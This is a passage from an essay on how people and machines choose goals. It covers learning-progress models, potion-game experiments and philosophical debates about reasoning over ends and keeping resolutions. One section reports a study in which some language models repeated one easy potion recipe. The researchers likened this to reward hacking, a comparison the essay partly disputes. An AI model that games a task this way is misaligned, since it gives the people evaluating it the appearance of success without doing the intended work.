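Suppose she likes a challenge, so *a* is −1, and she likes to improve, so *b* is 2. The easy puzzle has a utility of −1, the impossible one −0.5 and the learnable one −0.65 + 0.6 = −0.05. The learnable puzzle is therefore best. If she didn't care about progress, *b* would be 0, and the impossible puzzle would be best.

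People don't always choose the option with the highest utility, so researchers usually convert utilities into probabilities. The standard rule, called softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each utility and divides each result by their total. With these utilities, the student would choose the learnable puzzle about 49 per cent of the time, the impossible one 31 per cent and the easy one 19 per cent.

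Learning progress avoids the circularity because the student can measure it without already valuing the puzzle. But she still has to value improvement, and the formula doesn't explain why she should. Natural selection may have favoured animals that enjoyed getting better at things. Learning progress also doesn't distinguish worthwhile goals from worthless ones, since Rawls's grass-counter could get steadily faster at counting grass.

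### People choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people's choices follow learning progress. In their online game, 382 people could learn about four families of monsters. In each round, a player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, one feature decided the answer, so a monster with a big flame might like fries and one with a small flame salad. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, in the third the answer depended on two features together, and in the fourth the answers were random.

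After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players had 250 rounds in which they could choose any family. Each player earned a dollar, however well they did. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families because there would be a test. They told the other 186 only to choose whichever families they wished.

Players who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their rounds on the random family, more than on any other. Those who didn't expect one spent 33 per cent of their rounds on the easiest family. Even so, 52 of these 186 players mastered all three learnable families without anyone asking them to, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

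Ten and colleagues then fitted the utility formula to the choices of everyone who had mastered at least one family. They measured success and progress over a player's last 15 attempts at each family. For more than 70 per cent of players in each group, a formula with both success rate and learning progress described their choices better than a formula with only one. Of the players who mainly followed learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out low success rates.

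Players' weights on learning progress averaged only slightly above zero and varied widely, so some players seem to have avoided families on which they were improving. The researchers also estimated these weights from the same choices that determined how much each player learned, so it is hard to tell whether following progress caused the better results.

### Progress that doesn't show

Success rates can also miss progress. Someone trying every combination on a lock has a success rate of zero until she finds the right one, but each failure brings her closer by ruling out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues called this latent learning progress in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and designed a game to test whether people's choices depend on it.

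In the game, 175 university students learned to make six potions. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose a potion, added two or four ingredients in order and saw whether the flask filled up. Players earned nothing extra for succeeding. At the end, they had to make each potion four times without being told whether they were right.

A potion that uses two of four ingredients has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes, because the order matters. Molinaro and colleagues measured how much a player still had to rule out:

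share left = 1 − (different recipes tried ÷ possible recipes)

After nine different failures, the share left is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25, although the player's success rate is still zero. Once she finds the recipe, the share left drops to zero. A low share therefore means she is close to the answer or already has it.

The game also had a shortcut, because one four-ingredient recipe was made up of two of the two-ingredient recipes, one after the other. For example, if mushrooms and then a frog make a green potion, and a horseshoe and then a butterfly make a yellow one, all four in that order might make a purple one. On average, people found this recipe in about 17 attempts, compared with 22 for a four-ingredient recipe without a shortcut. A player who spots the shortcut can make a lot of latent progress at once.

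Molinaro and colleagues compared five models of how players chose potions. The model based on success rate and latent progress best described about 63 per cent of players. The same model with an added direct preference about potions with shared recipes best described another 22 per cent, and the model with ordinary learning progress best described 12 per cent. Players tended to avoid potions they could already make. Among the rest, they tended to prefer those with few recipes left to try.

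Molinaro and colleagues found that latent progress still explained players' choices best when they added a tendency to repeat choices to their models. They checked this because anyone who keeps trying the same potion will use up its possible recipes, so persistence could look like a preference for potions that are nearly solved. Another concern is that the game suits their theory unusually well, because players could rule out wrong recipes one by one, whereas a novelist can't do the same with bad first chapters.

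Many people kept trying one potion until they had solved it, and some went back over all the potions after solving them, as if to rehearse. Eight people kept returning to the few potions they could make. They were right 67 per cent of the time while they could choose, but only 46 per cent in the final test.

### Goals one can control

Amir and colleagues offer a different answer to the circularity. They propose that agents should prefer goals they can control with their limited resources. Their theory starts from the idea that a goal determines which differences matter. If a woman only wants to reach the park, all the routes there are equally good and she can treat them as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. A goal therefore sorts possible experiences into classes, each containing experiences that are equally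 good for that goal. (Strictly, it sorts probability distributions over experiences, since the same plan can turn out in different ways.)

A goal is controllable, in their sense, if the agent can reach every one of these classes by changing its behaviour in small enough steps. They measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities of what happens:

size of step = sum of new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

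Amir and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds intermediate goals when the final goal is too far away to reach in one step. Suppose a pianist gets through a difficult passage in 10 per cent of attempts and wants to do so in 90 per cent. Going straight there would be a step of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If the largest step she can manage is 0.6, she should aim first for 50 per cent, a step of 0.51, and then for 90 per cent, a step of 0.37. Their own example is a chess player who can plan only a few moves ahead. Checkmate is too distant to guide her opening moves, so she does better to develop her pieces and control the centre of the board.

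Amir and colleagues argue that this avoids the regress because being able to control the outcome is desirable whatever the goal. But the easiest goals to control are trivial. If someone regards all experiences as equally good, they form a single class and she is already in it. To rule out such goals, Amir and colleagues have to balance control against how many distinctions a goal makes, and something must determine how much each counts. They object to balancing value against mental effort on very similar grounds. Their proposal works better for choosing intermediate goals. It can explain why the chess player who wants to win aims for the centre, but not why she wants to win. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it by observing how people choose goals.

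### The autotelic loop

An autotelic agent is a person or machine that sets its own goals and finds reaching them rewarding. The potion game shows how such an agent can work. Suppose it gives success a weight of −4 and the share left a weight of −3, which are roughly typical of the values that Molinaro and colleagues estimated for people. It repeats five steps:

1. **Propose a goal.** The agent picks a two-ingredient potion it has never tried. Following the model, it starts with an estimated success rate of 1/6 and a share left of 1, so the potion's utility is −4 × 0.17 − 3 × 1, or about −3.7.
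2. **Attempt it.** The agent adds mushrooms and then a frog.
3. **Score the attempt.** The flask stays empty, so the score is 0. The score depends on the goal, since the same two ingredients might have been right for another potion.
4. **Learn.** The agent crosses off this recipe, which leaves 11 of the 12.
5. **Update the choice rule.** The agent moves each estimate part of the way towards the latest result, using the rule new estimate = old estimate + 0.7 × (result − old estimate). Its estimated success rate falls from 0.17 to 0.05, and its estimate of the share left falls from 1 to 0.94. The potion's utility rises to about −3.0.

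The failure has made the potion more attractive, because the agent is now closer to solving it. If the next attempt succeeds, the utility drops back to about −3.7. Further successes lower it towards −4, so the agent becomes more likely to choose a potion it hasn't solved.

Engineers have built machines that use similar loops. In some, one program proposes tasks and another learns to do them. Others choose goals at random, which can work surprisingly well. Still others use learning progress to avoid wasting time on impossible tasks. Cédric Colas and colleagues' CURIOUS, a program that controls a simulated robot arm, also selects tasks at which its performance is falling, so it practises skills it has begun to forget.

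The designers of these machines still choose the final goal, which is to keep learning, but people didn't choose to enjoy getting better at things either. An agent with a fixed list of goals also can't invent new ones. Some researchers have therefore used language models to suggest interesting new tasks, assuming that the models have learned what people find interesting from their training data.

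### Language models in the potion game

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested part of that assumption by giving the potion game to five language models. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, was trained on the results of psychology experiments. Each model played a text version of the game 50 times, with a record of its earlier attempts available. The researchers compared the results with those of the 175 students. Neither the students nor the models were told in advance that there would be a test.

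| Player | Right while learning | Right at test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while learning because they usually found one recipe, most often for an easy potion, and kept making it. In the test they had to make all six potions, and both models had a median score of 0.17, about what a player who knows only one recipe would get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion but usually didn't find its recipe.

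Molinaro and colleagues compare the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reward hacking, which is a little unfair because nobody had told the models to learn every recipe. The instructions described a game in which "you create potions by combining ingredients", and GPT-5 created many. The eight students who kept returning to a few familiar potions did something similar. The scores do show that GPT-5 and Qwen3, when left to choose for themselves, rarely set themselves the goal of learning something new, whereas most people did.

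Of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It repeated its choices and picked easy potions about as often as people did, and it sometimes went through all six potions in a regular cycle, as they did. But it learned much more than most people, and its scores varied less. None of the models closely matched any individual student. When Molinaro and colleagues compared players on all their measures together, each model typically differed more from the nearest student than students did from one another.

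People also tended to test recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, which the models rarely did. Someone who works through the recipes in order has to remember only the last one she tried. This method is less useful to a model with a complete record of its attempts. Molinaro and colleagues shortened the record, but the models did not become more systematic.

Asking models to reason step by step helped somewhat. GPT-5's test score rose from 0.22 to 0.32 and Qwen3's from 0.19 to 0.38, both still well below people's. Telling models to act like a student in a psychology experiment made little difference, and neither did replacing the potions with invented words. But when the potions became acrobatic moves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, and its learning score rose from 0.07 to 0.45. Results from a single version of a game can therefore mislead researchers about what a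 model will do.

The study has other limits. The models chose from a menu of six potions, so the results don't show what goals they would invent. In the main comparison, GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, and the students saw pictures while the models read text. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. Molinaro and colleagues tested one later model, GPT-5.4, which played the students' version of the game through a web page. It scored 0.27 while learning and 0.18 at test, and often repeated recipes that had already failed. They caution that a model playing this way may do badly because it has trouble seeing the game, not because of the goals it chooses.

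## Whether we can reason about what to aim at

A student can use the formula for choosing among puzzles to find which one suits her, but not to decide whether she ought to care about something other than success and progress. Many philosophers and economists think no amount of reasoning could settle that, because people can reason about how to get what they want but not about what to want.

### The instrumentalist argument

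Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, takes it for granted that he should heal his patients and asks how to do it. Aristotle may have meant only that people hold an end fixed during any one deliberation. The doctor doesn't question healing while he is treating someone, but he might later wonder whether to give up medicine.

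David Hume's view leaves less room for such questions. In *Of the will and direct passions*, he called reason the "slave of the passions", which included desires, hopes and fears. He thought passions could conflict with reason in only two ways. A man may fear something that isn't there or choose a plan that won't work, and he can reason his way out of either by discovering the mistake. In a later book, Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because illness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Amir and colleagues trace economists' models of choice to the same division between facts and values.

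We can set out the argument behind this view in three steps:

1. To reason about whether to have an end is to ask whether it serves some further end.
2. A person wants a final end for its own sake, so she has no further end to judge it by.
3. Therefore nobody can reason about whether to have a final end.

This conclusion is called instrumentalism, and Fehige (2001) defends a moderate version of it in *Instrumentalism*. He imagines a man who wants to get rid of a toothache, knows that only aspirin will help, has no other aim that the aspirin would interfere with, and still sees no reason to take it. We would think something was wrong with him. But if aspirin would satisfy none of his past, present or future desires, we would struggle to tell him why he should take it, so whether he has a reason seems to depend on his desires.

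In Fehige's special sense of *desire*, a woman desires an outcome if she would be pleased to picture it fully and vividly when she is sober, awake and undisturbed. So a plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still desires his children's happiness. Desires of this kind can conflict, and some can never be satisfied, so Fehige thinks people often have reason to change them. A man might try to stop wanting cigarettes, or to stop wanting a woman who will never love him. But on Fehige's view, the only reason for him to change a desire is to satisfy more of his desires overall. If Rawls's grass-counter really did desire to count grass, and nothing else he cared about was at stake, it would be rational for him to go on.

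### Making an end more specific

In 1962 the philosopher Aurel Kolnai published a reply to Aristotle called "Deliberation Is of Ends". One way to defend that claim is to deny the argument's first premise. Besides asking what an end leads to, we can ask what would count as achieving it. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds both questions in Aristotle. A cloak is a means of keeping warm, while playing a good match promotes a good season by being part of it. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that it takes practical wisdom to discover and specify an end.

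Suppose a woman who is leaving the army at 40 wants to do useful work. She could teach physics or join a flood-warning service. Either job would be useful work in itself rather than a means to it, so she has to decide what she means by "useful". When she imagines the flood service, she keeps wondering whether she would ever meet the people she had warned. She also wants to live near her sons, and the service would move her every two years. She concludes that she wants to work in her own town with people she can see she is helping. That rules out the flood service and some teaching jobs, such as recording lessons for a website.

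*Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) presents specification as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing what to do from a rule. Specification is possible because the ends we start with are not absolute. The woman, for example, never wanted every job that anyone could call useful. Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that people can avoid specifying their ends arbitrarily because some specifications fit better than others with their other ends, as the woman's fits with living near her sons.

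In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) objects that choosing a part of an end is not the same as choosing the end. A man can deliberate about whether to run two miles or ride his exercise bike without asking whether he should exercise. That is true, but the man already knows what exercise is, whereas the woman didn't know what she was looking for until she had thought about both jobs.

Fehige replies with one of Richardson's own examples. A politician plans to impress voters by helping homeless people. As he pictures the campaign in detail, he becomes appalled by their situation and disgusted by the idea of using them. He now wants to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson thinks the politician has deliberated his way to a new final end. Fehige thinks he has discovered an end he already had, since he was always someone who would care about homeless people if he pictured them fully. Fehige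 also questions whether someone ever wanted a thing if a closer look is enough to make him stop wanting it.

Richardson and Fehige disagree partly about what an end is. The politician may always have been disposed to care, but that disposition hadn't led him to do anything. If a goal is a represented outcome that guides sustained behaviour, he first had the goal of winning votes and later, by thinking, acquired the goal of helping. Fehige's view is hard to test, because he can describe any change of heart that follows careful thought as a discovery. But Fehige can fairly say that the thinking worked only because of what this politician was like. Another politician might picture the same people just as vividly and feel nothing, and specification alone wouldn't show that he had made a mistake.

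### The end of having something to live for

Schmidtz accepts that we reason by finding means to ends, but thinks that we can choose final ends in this way too. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and eventually practises surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original end "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

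Schmidtz argues that this does not make surgery only a means to having a career, because Kate's reason for choosing surgery differs from her reason for pursuing it. She chose it to settle on a career, and once she has settled on one she no longer has that aim. By contrast, if she had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then lost interest in prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. Schmidtz adds that learning to love writing may have helped him get a university job, but it would be strange if that meant he could never want to write after he retires.

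Kate could have settled on any of several other careers, so she needs a way to compare them. Schmidtz suggests that she ask how much each would give her to live for. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to make her feel competent. Surgery suits her talents, and other people would depend on her. The work should also be hard enough. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to put together. But a goal can also be too big, and someone may find more to live for in coaching a children's football team than in trying to end world hunger. Schmidtz thinks that if Kate still can't rank her options, at some point it becomes rational to pick one and hope to grow into it.

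Schmidtz also tries to show that every end in the chain can be justified. People start with an instinct to survive. Having things to live for strengthens their will to survive, which gives them a reason to look for such things. They choose careers and partners to have something to live for. They then need to survive to pursue what they have chosen, so they now have a reason to survive as well as an instinct. He admits that this is circular, but he thinks the circle is harmless because each link is a factual claim, such as that people with something to live for are more likely to survive.

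An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. Fehige even lists Schmidtz among thinkers with broadly instrumentalist views, though he adds that some of them are borderline cases. Schmidtz himself says that he has shown how final ends can be rational as choices, not as ends. His circle would also support some terrible ends. A young man who joins a violent cult may gain a great deal to live for and then look after his health so that he can serve the cult longer.

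Schmidtz's account depends on people growing into what they choose, and psychologists have tested this with small choices. In a typical experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may have slightly preferred the chosen item all along and revealed this by choosing it. (Fehige says much the same about the politician.) Later experiments controlled for this by also having people rate the items twice before choosing. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 results from such experiments and found that choosing still changed preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Choices therefore seem to create preferences as well as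 reveal them, although most of these experiments involved things like snacks and holidays, not careers.

### Learning from experience what to want

Kate decided on surgery before she had tried it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks that people can also learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn that certain clouds bring rain. In his example, Michelle discovers that she enjoys bringing a tree back to life, and then that she enjoys it because it is a challenge. He calls this reasoning practical induction because it moves from particular experiences to a general conclusion about what to pursue.

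Suppose an accountant has always thought she wanted a quiet job. A colleague falls ill, and she has to run a failing branch office for three months. To her surprise, she looks forward to going in. Her firm then gives her a branch of the same size that is doing well, and she is bored within weeks. She moves to a third branch, which is in trouble, and enjoys herself again. She concludes that she likes rescuing things that are going wrong, and turns down a comfortable promotion to do more of it. She reached this conclusion by using her enjoyment as evidence that the work was worth doing and comparing the branches to find out what she was enjoying, not by asking what rescuing offices would lead to.

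One objection is that the accountant wanted pleasure all along and has merely found a new way to get it. Millgram observes that no single sensation is common to all our pleasures. Someone who is elated may feel light-headed, have butterflies in her stomach, or be too absorbed in what she is doing to notice any feeling. So it is hard to say what the accountant was supposedly seeking before she ran the failing branch.

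Fehige answers differently. If picturing the failing branch vividly enough would have pleased the accountant, then in his sense she already desired the work. If even imagining it perfectly would not have pleased her, it is still better for her to change her desires now. He thinks a person's good consists in having her desires satisfied, so an instrumentalist would recommend the change too.

Millgram and Fehige would both advise the accountant to try the new job, because people can't imagine one perfectly. They disagree about whether she learns something about the work or only about herself. Her enjoyment isn't enough to settle this, because enjoyment can mislead. A man who wins on his first three visits to a casino has the same kind of evidence that gambling is worth pursuing. He can correct the mistake by getting more experience, as he could with a mistake about the weather. But if he still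 enjoys gambling while he loses his savings, he will have to appeal to other things he cares about to correct it.

### Desires about desires

The gambler might also wish that he didn't want to gamble. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, can want to have or not have certain desires. He described two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one hates his addiction and wants to act on a different desire. When he takes the drug, he acts against his own will in a way that a contented addict does not.

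A school offers to make one of its teachers the head. He wants the job, but he notices that he wants it because his old classmates would hear about it. He doesn't want to live for that. He would rather act on his interest in his pupils, and as head he would seldom see them. So he turns the job down, although his wish for status is as strong as ever. He has judged the wish by whether he wants it to direct his life, not by how well he could satisfy it.

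Instrumentalists reply that a desire about a desire is still a desire. Fehige accepts that we can have reasons to change what we want, but holds that these reasons ultimately rest on further desires, including the desire to have certain desires. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson raised a related question, which was why a higher-order desire should have any special authority. The teacher may disapprove of ambition only because his father did, and may come to wish that he didn't disapprove. If every desire must be backed by a higher one, the series has no end.

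Frankfurt later argued that a person can stop when he is wholehearted, that is, satisfied with his desire and not resisting it. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, he also thought that nobody can ask how to live "unless it is already the case that there are some things about which he ...". Schmidtz agrees but adds that these starting points need not be permanent, just as people outgrow childhood. This concedes something to Hume, because the teacher's reflection starts from concerns that he didn't reason his way into. But he can still reason about each of them by relying on the others, though he can't question them all at once.

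Derek Parfit offered a more direct challenge to instrumentalism in 1984. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain like everyone else, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that he will hate it when it comes. His preference seems irrational, although he has no false beliefs and the preference frustrates none of his present desires. An instrumentalist who considers only present desires has to accept it. Fehige can criticise it, because for simplicity he counts past and future desires too, and on Tuesday the man will badly want the pain to stop.

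But counting future desires has awkward results. Suppose a woman could take a pill that replaced her difficult ambitions with easy ones. Fehige thinks constantly changing projects would usually not be worthwhile, because people would need new skills, tools and friends, and would run out of enthusiasm. Without these drawbacks, he sees nothing wrong with changing one's desires to suit the world, as long as one remains the same person. Many people would refuse the pill because of what they care about now. According to instrumentalism, the woman should satisfy her desires, but this doesn't settle whether she should give priority to her current desires or the ones she would have after taking the pill.

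### Choices that change the chooser

No such pill exists, but having a child can do something similar. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make some of their largest choices in the way that decision theory recommends. For a woman who is deciding whether to become a mother, the argument runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally, she should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total.
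2. The value of having a child depends largely on what it would be like for her to be that child's mother.
3. She can't know what that would be like until she has done it.
4. So she can't give the outcome a value.
5. Having a child may also change what she cares about most. Even if she could put a value on it, she wouldn't know whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.
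6. So she can't choose rationally in this way.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it. Tasting a new fruit does this, but rarely changes anyone's life. A personally transformative experience changes a person's deepest preferences. Motherhood may do both. Paul advises the woman to ask instead whether she wants to discover what her life and preferences as a mother would be.

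One could reject the second premise. A woman may want a child so that her family will continue, or decide against one because she needs to look after her parents. Neither reason requires her to know what motherhood feels like. Paul's argument is more persuasive for people who choose by trying to imagine how each life would feel, as many are encouraged to do.

Other critics reject the step from the third premise to the fourth. Someone who has never tasted a fruit can still learn that nine out of ten people love it, and the woman can likewise ask mothers who resemble her. Some evidence suggests that people rely too little on such testimony. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed dating him made errors about half as large as women who had seen his photograph and profile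 did. People can also be badly wrong about lives they haven't lived. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues compared the moods of 49 people on kidney dialysis with those of 49 healthy people over a week and found hardly any difference, but the healthy people thought they would be much less happy on dialysis.

These studies show that testimony can be better than imagination at predicting how someone will feel, but they don't address the fifth premise. In one of Paul's examples, all your friends have become vampires and tell you that they love it. They are sincere, but they are judging by vampires' preferences. Mothers who say they have no regrets may be in a similar position.

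Richard Pettigrew takes up this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman's values are these:

| Self | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Now | 4 | 6 |
| In the future, after making that choice | 9 | 7 |

If she gives the three selves weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, having a child scores 0.2 + 2.0 + 3.6 = 5.8, and not having one scores 0.8 + 3.0 + 2.8 = 6.6. If she gives more weight to the future, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, having a child scores higher, at 7.3 to 6.9. She doesn't need to be certain of the future values. The 9 could be an average of an 80 per cent chance of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of 5, which she might estimate from what other mothers say.

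This shows that a choice can follow clear rules even when the chooser's values will change. But the choice depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting them. An instrumentalist might say the weights just express how much the woman now cares about her other selves. The scores also have to be on a common scale, and it is hard to say what makes a 9 for her future self worth more than a 6 for her present one.

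People who don't expect to change will find it difficult to give weight to a future self. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported changing more over the past ten years than people ten years younger expected to change over the next ten. In one survey, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. Some of the gap may come from people exaggerating how much they had changed. Still, the results suggest that many people who try Pettigrew's method will fill in the bottom row of the table with numbers too close to those in the middle row.

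### Aspiration

People often change their values slowly and on purpose, though Paul describes transformation as a leap. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a course in classical music because she wants to learn to appreciate it. At first, she falls asleep during symphonies. She promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end, and she wants a good mark. She knows these are poor reasons and hopes to replace them. After a month she can follow a theme through a movement and wants to hear what happens to it. After two years she listens for the music's sake, and only then can she properly say what she was aiming for.

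Callard calls the student's early reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate reasons she doesn't have yet. An aspirant works towards a value that she grasps only partly, and she knows that her reasons are provisional. Kate's case is different because several careers would have satisfied her, whereas no other hobby would give the student what she is looking for. Paul's problem is also less severe for the student. She never has to compare her present life with one she can't imagine, because at each stage she understands enough to take the next step.

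The obvious objection is that the student must already have a desire that explains her effort, perhaps for the mark, for her friends' approval, or to be a cultured person. Bernard Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if she could reach the decision to do it by reasoning from what already motivates her. Callard can answer that desires like these would be satisfied too soon. A student who wanted only a mark would stop after the exam, and one who wanted only to impress her friends could stop once she sounded knowledgeable.

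A better candidate is the desire to appreciate whatever music lovers appreciate. People often want things they can describe but don't understand, as when a child who has never been in a laboratory wants to be a scientist. Neither a mark nor pretending would satisfy this desire, and it explains why the student keeps going, so the objection succeeds in accounting for her effort. It explains less well why she later thinks she has learned something. She believes her old view of symphonies was mistaken, not just that her tastes have changed. Callard takes such judgments at face value, which requires that music really has a value for the student to discover. An instrumentalist can reply that people who join cults also come to believe their old views were mistaken.

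If provisional reasons can give way to better ones, people should sometimes continue an activity after their provisional reasons for it disappear. In an experiment Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy reported in 2009, students paid to visit a gym at least eight times in a month still went more often than other students after the payments ended. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy later found a similar effect, but it had largely faded after the winter holiday. Even a lasting effect wouldn't show that the students had come to value exercise, because they might only have formed a habit. To test Callard's account, researchers would have to track people's reasons over time as well as their behaviour.

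### Drifting into large decisions

The woman considering motherhood and the music student both know that they are trying to settle something important, but many people don't. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a big decision as one that changes a person, can't be undone, and is made in full awareness of both facts. The person also keeps thinking about the option she rejected, as a life she might have had. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted such decisions with drifting, in which someone makes small choices from day to day and sees only later that together they have changed the course of his life.

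For example, a graduate takes a summer job with an insurance company. He agrees to stay until Christmas because he has nothing else lined up. The company then offers to pay for a qualification, and it would be silly to refuse. He buys a flat near the office. At 45 he is an actuary, and he can't remember deciding to become one.

Each step was a sensible means to something he wanted at the time, but the steps may have led to a career he would not have chosen. Suppose that at 22 he would have valued a life in forestry 10 points more than a life in insurance, and could have switched without losing anything. He never made the comparison, because he was only deciding what to do that summer. By the time he makes it, he would lose 12 points by retraining and moving, so it is rational for him to stay. He can use instrumental reasoning to decide what to do at each step, but not to decide when to stop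 and consider his life as a whole.

Drifting doesn't always turn out badly. Schmidtz points out that people can acquire ends through habit, without noticing, and that someone who is already absorbed in what he does has no practical need to find a reason for doing it. The actuary's career may give him plenty to live for. Small steps also let him learn from experience, as the accountant did, but only if he pays attention to how each one goes while he can still leave.

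Paul's and Pettigrew's accounts concern people who stop to compare two possible lives, so they apply less often if drifting is common. In 2005 Wendy Manning and Pamela Smock reported interviews with 115 young adults who had lived with a partner. Many said they had never deliberately decided to move in together. They had stayed over more and more often until one of them had little reason to keep a separate home. These interviews closely fit Ullmann-Margalit's description of drifting, though people may misremember how a relationship began, and moving in together is easier to undo than having a child.

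Even people who do face a decision may put it off. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds, for instance about whether to leave a job or a partner, could decide by coin toss. They made more than 20,000 tosses. People whose coin came up for change were more likely to make one, and among those facing an important decision, they were also happier on average six months later. The volunteers weren't typical, many didn't answer the later surveys, and they reported their own happiness. But the tosses were random, so the difference is unlikely to come only from happier people being more willing to change. The result supports Schmidtz's advice that someone who can't rank her options should eventually pick one, and suggests that many people wait too long before they do.

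## Keeping a goal and giving it up

The people who let a coin decide whether they should leave a job were reconsidering a choice that most people don't question on most days. A nurse doesn't ask herself every morning whether to be a nurse. She may be in the wrong career, but she would get little work done if she kept reconsidering it.

### Settling things in advance

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explained why people need settled intentions. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train on Friday evening to visit her sister. Her decision raises new questions, such as who will feed the cat. It also rules out plans that conflict with it, so when a friend suggests dinner on Friday, she says no without comparing the dinner with the visit. She can want to do both, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. She doesn't reconsider the trip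 unless something prompts her to.

Bratman thought people need intentions mainly because they have limited time and information. Someone who could instantly work out the best action could wait until Friday to choose Friday's train. She would still need to coordinate with other people, since the sister she is visiting has to know when to expect her. Intentions also settle questions that desires leave open. If the 7.10 and 7.40 trains are equally good, a traveller can pick one and plan around it without preferring it.

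Bratman defended general habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering plans, which can be worthwhile even though they sometimes go wrong. The woman could miss a better plan that turns up on Wednesday, for example, because she isn't looking for one. Bratman did not claim that deciding to do something adds a reason to do it. If it did, people could turn bad plans into good ones by adopting them. Suppose rethinking a plan takes the woman 1 unit of effort, and finding a better plan is worth 5. If a better plan exists 10 per cent of the time, rethinking gains her 0.5 on average, which is less than the effort it takes, so she should keep her plan. If one exists 30 per cent of the time, rethinking gains her 1.5 and is worth the effort.

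In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested a similar idea with simulated robots, which scored points by filling holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. "Bold" robots finished each plan before making another, and "cautious" robots reconsidered after every step. The bold robots scored more when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted less time thinking, but the cautious ones did better when it changed quickly. How stubborn an agent should be therefore depends partly on how fast its surroundings change.

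Bratman's defence applies only while a person treats the decision as settled. If the woman learns on Thursday that her sister will be away and sees that the trip is now pointless, her earlier decision gives her no reason to go.

### Refusing to reopen a decision

The philosopher Richard Holton went further in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He wrote about resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand later temptation. In one of his examples, Homer resolves to start running on Saturday mornings. When the alarm goes off, he is comfortable in bed and has had a tiring week. He wonders whether he could start next weekend, and whether he wants to be a morning runner at all.

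If Homer thinks it over now, he may sincerely conclude that he should stay in bed. Temptation has changed his judgement as well as his desires, so advising him to do what he thinks best won't help. Richard Holton argued that it can be rational for Homer not to reconsider. He can remind himself of his resolution, and even of his reasons for it, without reconsidering it. On this view, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's judgement. Homer would be weak-willed to go back to sleep, even if by then he thought it best.

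The charge of stubbornness is more serious here, because someone can also use a resolution to protect a terrible goal. A recruit to a cult may resolve to ignore his doubts because the leaders have told him that doubts are temptations. Richard Holton accepted that it is sometimes irrational not to reconsider a resolution. His argument works for Homer because Homer was a better judge on Friday afternoon than he is at six on Saturday morning. If the recruit made his resolution after a week without much sleep, his later doubts deserve more trust.

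It also matters whether the person foresaw the difficulty. The marathon runner expected rain when she entered the race, but not a stress fracture, so only the fracture is a reason to reconsider running it.

Both philosophers therefore defend stubbornness only within limits. Whether people stay within those limits is a question for psychologists.

### Crossing the Rubicon

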